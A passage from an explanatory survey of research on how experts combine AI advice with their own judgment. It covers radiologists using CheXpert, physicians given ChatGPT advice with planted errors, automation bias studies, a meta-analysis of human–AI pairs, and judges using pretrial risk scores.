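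Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume the person is trying to be understood. Someone who wanted L would put the block on top, because that move is unambiguous, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that the person wants A. They prove that for a certain class of assistance games, this reasoning reveals the goal in one move and gives the best possible joint strategy. Their evidence is the proofs and the block-building example.

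Critics of this approach note that it depends on the person intending to send a signal. Someone who wants shape L but puts a block at the side without thinking will now get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the person at least has a move that produces each shape, which was not true before. This helps people who learn how the robot interprets them, though it gives them one more thing to learn.

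A machine can also check whether its model of the person fits. Someone choosing at random would take the long road on twenty mornings in a row about once in a million times, so if the dispatcher did this, the depot's system could detect that its model of her was wrong. To find out why she prefers the long road, the system would have to ask her or offer her a different choice.

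## Controlled experiments on experts who receive machine advice

A researcher can test how advice affects an expert's decisions by changing the advice and keeping everything else the same. A randomised trial assigns the advice by chance, so the advice is the likely cause of any difference in decisions too large to be luck. An experiment with 227 radiologists found that they gave an AI's predictions too little weight. A trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan found that wrong advice from ChatGPT lowered their scores sharply. Both results could be true of the same doctor, since someone who gives advice too little weight can still do worse when it is wrong.

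### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The experiment's AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gives a probability for each of a list of findings, such as an opaque patch in the lung. CheXpert uses only the image, while a radiologist normally also has the patient's history, which here meant the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. History can help when the image is ambiguous. For example, an opaque patch may be fluid, pus or blood, and pus from pneumonia is more likely if the patient has had a persistent cough.

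The radiologists worked in four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and the patient's history, with the X-ray and AI predictions, and with all three. Because radiologists differ widely in skill, every participant worked both with and without the AI. Of the 227 radiologists, 159 saw new patients in each condition. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier assessments. The other 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. These last two groups show how a radiologist's assessment of the same patient changes when the AI's prediction is added.

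For each finding, radiologists moved a slider to show how probable they thought it was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with five chest specialists at another hospital, who read every case. They counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%.

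### Context helped, but predictions did not

The main analysis covers two broad findings: opaque patches in the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it. CheXpert ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did. Given one patient with a finding and one without, it assigns the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time. An ideal combination of its prediction and a typical radiologist's opinion would raise this to 88%.

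When radiologists saw predictions from the AI, CheXpert, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. But their answers came no closer to the specialists' on average, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%, a small but statistically significant gain.

The average effect was about zero because gains and losses cancelled out. CheXpert's predictions helped when they put the probability of a finding near zero, and did harm when they put it in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed the performance of those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Free advice cannot hurt an ideal reasoner on average, so an ideal reasoner would not show this pattern.

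Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same data for 15 findings and got a slightly more favourable result. The radiologists were right 90.09% of the time without the AI and 90.61% with it. These figures are high because most findings are absent in most patients, and someone who marked every finding as absent would also score above 90%.

Martin also examined which radiologists gained most. Less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches her accuracy. Better calibration was also associated with larger gains among radiologists of similar accuracy. One standard deviation of better calibration went with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, nearly as large as the average gain. Radiologists who know how accurate they are may be better at judging when to defer. However,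 these are associations, and the one with calibration was not statistically significant in several of the smaller samples Martin checked.

### How radiologists combined the two sources

To explain the losses, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's opinion before and after seeing the prediction with what an ideal reasoner would have concluded. They fitted a formula that can be written with odds, where a probability of 50% is odds of 1 and a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25:

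odds with AI = (own odds)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both this evidence (b = 1) and her own assessment (d = 1), and calculates the strength in light of what she already knows from the X-ray. The radiologists had a d of 0.88 and a b of only 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's evidence "automation neglect".

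Predictions did harm because of the radiologists' second mistake, the correlation neglect described in the mathematical models. They acted as if the AI's prediction were independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same image. Underweighting alone would not have done harm, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves toward the right answer, but not far enough.

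Suppose a finding is present in 15% of patients. A radiologist estimates a 50% chance from the X-ray, and the AI predicts 30%. On its own, the AI's prediction is evidence for the finding, because it is twice the usual rate. If the AI had used entirely separate evidence, the correct estimate would be 71%. With a weight of b = 0.26 on the AI's prediction, the radiologist moves up to only 56%. But the AI's lower prediction is based on the same shadow on the X-ray, so besides giving the prediction too little weight, she has probably raised her estimate when she should have lowered it.

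Agarwal and colleagues sorted readings by how this second mistake should affect them. The error in the table is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict (0 or 1). It averaged 0.22 across the whole experiment.

| Expected effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
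| Moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero, so the table explains why there was no average benefit. Radiologists lowered their probabilities when CheXpert was confident that a finding was absent, which contradicts the rival explanation that fear of lawsuits makes them willing to raise a probability but not to lower it.

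The estimates of b and d are less secure than the comparison of average errors because they depend on a statistical model of what an ideal reasoner would have believed, and because Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister that part of the analysis. The weights also varied among the radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the AI.

### Dividing the cases between people and machines

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own reading, a hospital might do better to keep the two apart. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The choice depends on the AI's prediction, the roughly $10 cost of a radiologist's reading, and the harm from mistakes. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that the median radiologist regards a false alarm as half as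 bad as a missed finding. A radiologist with that view should recommend follow-up whenever the probability p that the finding is present is above one-third, because the expected harm of a miss, 2p, is then greater than that of a false alarm, 1 − p.

For opaque patches in the lung, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists should take over more cases, up to about half, and most of these should go to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. CheXpert did better alone than a radiologist who saw its prediction when it gave a finding a very low probability, but radiologists did better without it when its prediction was uncertain. If radiologists were ideal reasoners, many more cases would go to a radiologist and the AI together. The recommendation to separate them therefore depends on the two mistakes, and would be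 weaker if training corrected them.

The calculation also depends on whose opinion counts as correct. CheXpert outperformed 78% of the radiologists when judged against the five specialists, but only 43% when judged against the other participants' average opinion. A hospital that trusted its ordinary radiologists' consensus would therefore have less reason to hand cases to the machine. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a better program could take on more cases. Agarwal and colleagues considered one finding at a time, and left open whether radiologists would behave differently if they knew the AI had passed them a case because it was difficult.

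Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's four authors, and the physician Eric Topol turned the idea into a proposal for hospitals in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a summary by the Radiological Society of North America, they describe three arrangements:

- AI first: the AI does the early work, such as assembling the patient's context from health records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
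- Doctor first: the radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- Case allocation: the AI handles some cases, a radiologist handles others, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could use more than one of these arrangements. A trauma centre might let the AI go first on chest X-rays overnight and have the doctor go first when teaching trainees. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes.

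The radiology experiment supports case allocation much more directly than it supports the other two ways of dividing the work. Even when the AI and the radiologist do separate tasks, the radiologist may rely on evidence from the AI. If the AI's summary of the health record leaves out a cough, she may never learn of it, and she would have no independent assessment to check the summary against. Having the doctor diagnose first avoids this problem for the diagnosis itself, but the AI then cannot catch anything the doctor missed.

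### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences and several hospitals deliberately added errors to a language model's advice, whereas CheXpert's errors were the model's own. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases (vignettes) and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases. The errors were subtle but serious, and the researchers judged that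 a trained doctor should be able to spot them.

Assessors, who did not know which group each physician was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
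| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model. The raw difference in top-diagnosis accuracy is almost the same as the adjusted difference in the reasoning score, so the two are easy to confuse. Reports of the trial usually mention "14 points", which is the adjusted difference in the reasoning score.

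The two measures also overlap. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* copies its scoring rules from the trial's registration, which gives 18 points for the best final diagnosis and at most 1 point for any other item. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave 2 points for the best final diagnosis. Under the later rules, a physician who reasons well but accepts a wrong final diagnosis loses a large part of the score.

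The averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If those three account for the whole adjusted difference, the errors lowered physicians' scores by about 28 points per flawed case. NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so many never saw the errors. If those participants were unaffected, the loss among physicians who did consult ChatGPT was about 40 points per flawed case.

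That loss can't all be attributed to automation bias, because the comparison group had correct advice on the three flawed cases. Suppose physicians score 70% on a case without help and 85% with correct advice. A physician who recognised the bad advice and ignored it would score 70%, 15 points below the comparison group, without having been misled. The trial had no third group working without advice, so it can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the lack of correct advice, or show whether these physicians would have been better off without ChatGPT.

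A mistaken note from a colleague or an error in a reference book might have misled the same physicians just as badly. The trial cannot rule this out, because every planted error appeared in ChatGPT's advice. If the source makes no difference, the trial still shows that bad advice is dangerous, but it gives no reason to think that physicians are less critical of machines than of people. Even then, the risk could be larger with a machine, since one faulty system can give the same wrong advice in many hospitals.

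### A traffic light for doubtful advice

In a second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a way to help physicians notice bad advice (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026). The 72 participants, again trained in the use of AI, diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For all participants, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations, and the other half also saw two cues.

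The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, given to physicians as a guide to its general reliability. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. According to the trial's registration, as copied by the website Syfrah (2026), the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, an average rating of 80% would produce a red light.

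Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be anything from slight to almost as large as the loss in the first trial. Everyone saw either both cues or neither, so the result does not show which one worked. Each physician's score also combines cases with good and bad advice. Some of the gain may have come from physicians questioning wrong advice when they saw a red light, and some from doubtful physicians accepting correct advice when they saw an orange or green one.

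The planted errors may have been too easy for the light to detect. When a researcher inserts a mistake into ChatGPT's answer, other language models are not especially likely to make the same mistake, so they can often catch it. ChatGPT's own mistakes are more likely to come from cases that are hard for all such models. If all three raters share the mistake, the light turns green next to a wrong diagnosis and gives the physician another reason to believe it. A trial that used the models' natural errors would test the idea much better.

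### Aircraft identification and experience with AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants received suggestions from a person or an AI that the researchers described as either highly competent or less competent.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more were prone to automation bias, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the description of the adviser's competence.

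The curve suggests one reason why a 20-hour course did not protect the physicians in Pakistan. A short course may make people familiar enough with a system to use it readily, but not enough to know where it fails. This is only a guess, because the aircraft experiment did not train anyone. It compared members of the public who already differed in their knowledge of AI, and probably also in age, education and occupation. Unlike the physicians, they had no professional skill at the task.

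A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public and found the cadets less prone to automation bias. It presents this as encouraging evidence about military training in decision-making and AI. But the academy selects its cadets carefully, so the difference may have existed before they arrived. The cadets also took part as individuals, whereas real military decisions pass through a chain of command.

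Experience with a particular system can also change how much experts rely on it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. This was not a randomised experiment, and the change could reflect well-founded trust, fading vigilance or both. Still, the change suggests that the underweighting Agarwal and colleagues measured over a few sessions might not last through years of use.

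### Why experts both ignore and follow machines

The format of the advice explains part of the difference between the trials. CheXpert gave a probability for each finding, and a radiologist can adjust an estimate slightly toward it. ChatGPT's recommendations named diagnoses, and a physician who has to name just one can only accept or reject the suggestion. A slight inclination to trust the machine therefore has no effect in many cases but changes the diagnosis in others.

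An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how strongly a definite answer can influence even radiologists. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. They had written the suggestions themselves but presented them as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

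| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The participants who underweighted CheXpert were also radiologists, so profession does not explain the difference. Wrong suggestions had less effect on radiologists with more experience reading mammograms, but even the most experienced group correctly read fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

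The accuracy of the advice also differed. CheXpert's predictions often indicated uncertainty through intermediate probabilities, such as 40%. The planted errors in the mammogram experiment and the first Pakistan trial came with no such indication. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had also seen CheXpert's performance figures and fifty examples of its output. The mammogram readers had seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so their trust was a reasonable response to misleading evidence.

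The studies differ most in what the researchers measured. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weight that radiologists gave to all predictions, good and bad. Researchers in the other trials measured what happened when the advice was wrong, where any reliance counts as too much. For example, a doctor might disagree with a machine in 100 cases, of which the machine is right in 80, and switch to its answer 40% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Researchers who studied only the machine's 20 errors would find that she accepted 8 of them and conclude that she relies on it too much, while those who studied only its 80 right answers would find that she rejected 48 and conclude that she relies on it too little. If either she or the machine is always right, she gets 44 of the 100 cases right (32 by switching and 12 by keeping her own answer), but would have got 80 by always switching. Her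 main problem is that she can't tell the machine's right answers from its wrong ones, and a general instruction to trust it more or less would not teach her how.

A trial with unaltered advice shows how much accuracy physicians can lose by rejecting good answers. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who used a language model alongside conventional references with physicians who used the references alone. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 participants had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it. Physicians with the model therefore missed most of the available gain, much as the radiologists did. The Pakistan trials used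 later training and ready-made recommendations, either of which may have made physicians more willing to accept the advice.

### From vignettes to patients

A vignette puts all the relevant facts on one page. With a real patient, a doctor can ask further questions, order a test, consult a colleague or wait a day to see whether a fever falls, and so has more chances to catch a machine's mistake. But doctors also have many other patients waiting, which leaves them less time to look for mistakes. A vignette trial cannot show which effect is stronger.

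The radiology experiment was closer to ordinary work. Its participants often read images remotely for a living, and used an interface like their usual one. They were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and those offered a bonus for accuracy did not respond significantly differently to the AI, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the results. Unlike in ordinary work, though, their answers did not affect anyone's treatment, and they filled in probabilities for a list of findings instead of writing a report.

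The planted errors exaggerate how often physicians meet bad advice. In the Pakistan trials, half of the recommendations were wrong. If a flawed recommendation lowers performance by 28 points and a real system makes such errors in one case out of twenty, the average loss is 1.4 points per case, which the benefit of the other nineteen recommendations might easily outweigh. Rare errors could also be harder to catch, because a doctor who has seen nineteen good recommendations has little reason to check the twentieth, in which case the 28-point figure would be too low. Testing this with fewer planted errors would require far more than six cases to observe enough mistakes.

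The trials sample few errors as well as few doctors. The first Pakistan trial had 22 physicians in each group, and the upper end of its interval for the effect, 8.3 to 19.7 points, is more than twice the lower end. All 22 physicians in the group with flawed advice saw the same three errors. Recruiting a thousand more physicians would give a precise estimate of the harm from those three errors, but would reveal little about the harm from an error that was easier to spot.

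## What the experiments show when pooled

A meta-analysis averages many experiments, so its result depends less on any one machine, task or group of people than the result of a single experiment does. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people did better with a machine than alone, but the pair did worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better.

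### One scale for 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues found 5,126 papers, of which 74 met their conditions. The main condition was that a paper had to report how well the people did alone, how well the machine did alone and how well they did together. Many experiments had several versions or several measures of performance, so the 74 papers yielded 370 effect sizes.

Some of the experiments measured accuracy, others error or quality. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. Suppose people average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If they average 75 with a machine's help, g is about 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect. If the standard deviation were 2, a gain of only 1 point would give the same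 g, so g does not show whether a gain matters in practice.

On average, the pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Both results can hold because the second comparison uses a higher baseline. On the test above, people would score 70 alone and 76.4 with the machine, which is 2.3 points below the machine's score of 78.7 alone.

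The figure of 0.64 may be somewhat high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, a common sign that disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern in the comparison with the better partner.

### Where pairs gained and where they lost

| Experiments | Pair against the better partner (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
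| The machine was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Each partner had set parts of the task | 0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

Joint performance depended heavily on whether the person or the machine was better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, so the result depended on whether people knew when to overrule it. The AI was right 73% of the time in both the fake hotel review and bird experiments, but people alone outperformed it only on the birds. For every 100 reviews, people introduced four more errors than they corrected. For every 100 birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes.

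The overall figure of −0.23 therefore depends partly on which experiments researchers chose to run. If 30% of the experiments were people-led and 70% were machine-led, the figure would be about −0.24. With an even split, it would be −0.04.

About 85% of the 370 effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options, and only 34 came from creation tasks, such as writing text or making images. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work usually includes routine parts that a machine can take over, such as filling in the standard passages of a document. In most decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the machine each did the whole job and the person then picked an answer. Only three experiments divided the task between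 person and machine in advance, too few to show whether this helps.

Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, although researchers had put much of their effort into both.

Vaccaro and colleagues also estimate that 97.7% of the variation between experiments in the comparison with the better partner came from something other than sampling error. The interval of −0.39 to −0.07 describes the average experiment, so a hospital could not use it to predict how its own doctors would do with a particular program.

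### Thirty cases and no feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers to record how much chance participants had to learn. In the typical experiment, participants worked through 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. All the experiments took place in a laboratory or online, and none gave participants a second task to do at the same time.

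Ralph Hertwig, who co-wrote the paper, showed in an experiment with two buttons that people choose differently when they learn the odds from experience. They may also choose differently when they learn from experience how far to trust a machine. Thirty cases are few to learn from, even with feedback. Someone who sees a machine get 22 of 30 right knows its accuracy only to within about 16 percentage points either way, and knows still less about which kinds of case it gets wrong.

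Ten of the 74 studies told participants the right answers. Berger and colleagues compared these ten studies with the rest, using a method that adjusts for possible publication bias.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Pair against the better partner (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
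| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

This may be why explanations seemed useless in the original analysis. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people can learn which explanations to believe only if they later find out which answers were right.

The evidence that feedback helps is thin. Both intervals for feedback include zero, and one paper, with tasks on beer reviews, Amazon reviews and law-school admission questions, supplied 36 of the 98 effect sizes. No study varied only the feedback, so the studies with feedback may have done better for other reasons. Berger and colleagues ask for experiments that do this. In three studies with case-by-case data, they found that people learned over time to side with a better machine if they had informative signals. That reduces the losses, but people who always side with the machine can only equal its performance,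 so they have to learn where it fails if they are to beat it.

Feedback can also be scarce at work. If the dispatcher sends the truck by the long road, she may never hear whether the river road was open.

### A benchmark known only afterwards

Vaccaro and colleagues used the results to identify whether the human or the machine was the better partner, but an organisation has to choose before it has results. Suppose that in one department doctors are right 80% of the time and the machine 85%, that these figures are reversed in a second department, and that doctors working with the machine are right 83% of the time in both. Each pair falls 2 points short of the better partner. But a manager who didn't know which partner was better and chose one by tossing a coin would average 82.5%, slightly worse than the pairs.

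Choosing the better partner after seeing the scores also overstates how well that partner did, because the higher of two scores is partly luck. If two partners are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.1 on the scale of g, the higher score will be about 0.06 too high on average. This bias is too small to explain −0.23, but it shifts the estimate in the same direction.

A manager can test which arrangement works best instead of guessing. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro warns that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have, and recommends randomised experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. The manager will need to test again whenever the AI changes.

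Ferrario, Facchini and Durán raise a more general objection in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. Calculating complementarity requires knowing the right answers, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to follow the machine's advice on her current patient. They propose treating complementarity as evidence that a way of working is reliable, which gives a patient or a regulator some reason to accept its results.

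Ferrario, Facchini and Durán argue that complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A doctor who always defers to a perfect machine is perfectly reliable but never shows complementarity. A person and a machine who are each right 30% of the time show it if they are right 40% of the time together, but nobody should rely on them. The measure also ignores time, so a one-point gain that doubles the reading time counts the same as a ten-point gain that adds none. They regard complementarity as strong evidence of reliability only when the gain is large enough to matter, lasts through updates to the machine and does not wear out the people involved.

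### Generative AI in the 2026 update

The latest experiments in the 2024 review date from seven months after ChatGPT's release, and most tested older kinds of AI, so the review's average describes those systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, notes that the review found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that pairs were catching up.

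A newer pooled result shows no sign of that. In AutoAnalysis, Vaccaro and colleagues use AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers, and they repeat the analysis as new work appears. The run of October 26, 2026 covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies were in the 2024 review. Compared with people alone, pairs had a g of 0.53 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61), based on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Compared with the better partner, they had a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 without eight unusual experiments. The old and new intervals overlap a lot, so pairs may not have got any worse.

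The second figure is based on only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the first. About seven in eight experiments with generative AI therefore did not test the AI alone in a way the analysis could use.

Some of the 2024 patterns changed. People gained a lot from an AI that was better than they were, but not from one that was worse. So the most encouraging result of 2024, that people and AI together beat the better partner when that partner was the person, did not clearly reappear. Explanations were now associated with larger gains over people alone. Dividing the work was associated with better results compared with both people alone and the better partner, as Vaccaro and colleagues had hoped in 2024. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat these patterns as ideas for experiments.

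The agents may have made mistakes, so Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company check 30 more. That model's decisions matched the agents' for 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. For readers interested in current systems, a larger problem is that the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which usually appear long after the models they tested.

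Copying could also explain why people do better with an AI than alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), a single study, estimates that help from the small model Llama-3.1-8B raised people's performance by an average of 16 percentage points, while help from GPT-4o raised it by 24. To separate copying from collaboration, the study divides the problems into those the AI could solve alone and those it could not. The results suggest that the gains came from skill in questioning the AI and checking its answers, rather than from passively accepting them.

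### A machine that solves 83% of very hard cases

Medical diagnosis shows how much machines working alone have improved. In October 2026 Microsoft published a test of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in the journal *Science*, using 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. As Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, the doctor or system starts with a short summary and has to ask questions and order tests to learn more. Park (2026) reports in the Korean news report *Better Than Doctors* that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the cases, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and internet search and 22% for physicians without them. On a set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

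*A Top Journal Vindicates the "AI Doctor"* (ifeng, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays five doctors. One of the five looks for evidence against the diagnosis the others favour, which is much of what a human partner is supposed to contribute. In one case, a patient kept falling, had weak legs and bruised easily. GPT-5 alone pursued a diagnosis of a nerve disorder. MAI-DxO connected the patient's bleeding gums and lost teeth with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, tested for vitamin C, and found scurvy.

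These figures compare the system with doctors working without it, but a rough calculation shows how hard complementarity would be to achieve. In 100 such cases, the system gets 17 wrong. If a physician is right on 36% of those, as on the rest, she can correct about 6. For the pair to beat the system, she would have to change fewer than 6 of its 83 right answers to wrong ones. If she instead kept her own answer as often as the clinicians did in the four studies where the AI was better, the pair would get about 53 right, compared with 36 for her alone and 83 for the system alone.

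The gap would be smaller in ordinary practice. The physicians tested were generalists, and Park reports the objection that hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. The cases were also simulations. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that they did not show what would happen to patients, a question Microsoft intends to study with a Boston hospital.

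## Field studies of judges who use risk scores

Most of the experiments so far used simulated cases or decisions that affected nobody. In American bail hearings, judges decide about real people and often see a computed risk score, and courts record much of what happens next. Studies of these decisions seem to conflict. In Dane County, Wisconsin, an algorithm alone did worse than a judge, but in a large mid-Atlantic city another algorithm did better than about 90% of judges.

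### What a judge decides and what a score predicts

Soon after an arrest, a judge sets the terms on which the accused person can go home until the case ends. In Dane County, the judge mainly chooses between a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) and cash bail (a sum the person has to deposit before release). A person who goes home may miss a court date or commit a crime, while one who can't pay bail stays in jail without a conviction and might have caused no trouble if released. A judge can weigh these errors as a radiologist weighs missed findings against false alarms. If she considers a new crime four times as bad as an unnecessary detention, and detention would prevent the crime, she should detain the person when the chance of a crime is above 20%.

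A pretrial risk score uses court records to estimate the chance that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known one, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA is a weighted checklist of nine factors, which include age but are mostly earlier convictions and missed court dates. It doesn't use race or gender. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for committing a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning of violence. A separate formula turns these into a recommendation. The formula depends on how bad a county considers each kind of error, so two counties could make different recommendations from the same scores.

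Pretrial risk tools' predictions are better than chance but far from precise. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six such tools. Given one defendant who later commits misconduct and one who does not, these tools score the first higher 64% to 73% of the time.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers can observe misconduct only among defendants who were released, which makes a judge's decisions hard to evaluate. This is called the selective-labels problem. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 commit a crime. Nobody knows what the other 20 would have done. If 2 of them would have committed a crime, the judge jailed 18 people needlessly, but if 15 would have, she jailed only 5 needlessly. An algorithm that would have released some of those 20 is just as hard to evaluate.

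Researchers can't assume that the detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for a reason that the records omit, such as a threat to a witness. Considering the best and worst cases doesn't help much either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried this for the mid-Atlantic city and could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

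Judges have the same gap in their own experience, because a judge may hear about a release that went badly but never learns that someone she jailed would have done no harm if released.

### The Dane County trial

The Dane County trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A court clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the judge received the PSA scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only in even-numbered cases. In all cases, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes described the arrested person's job, family or criminal history.

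In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The counts below come from Imai and colleagues' earlier analysis of almost the same data.

| Decision and outcome | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
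| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

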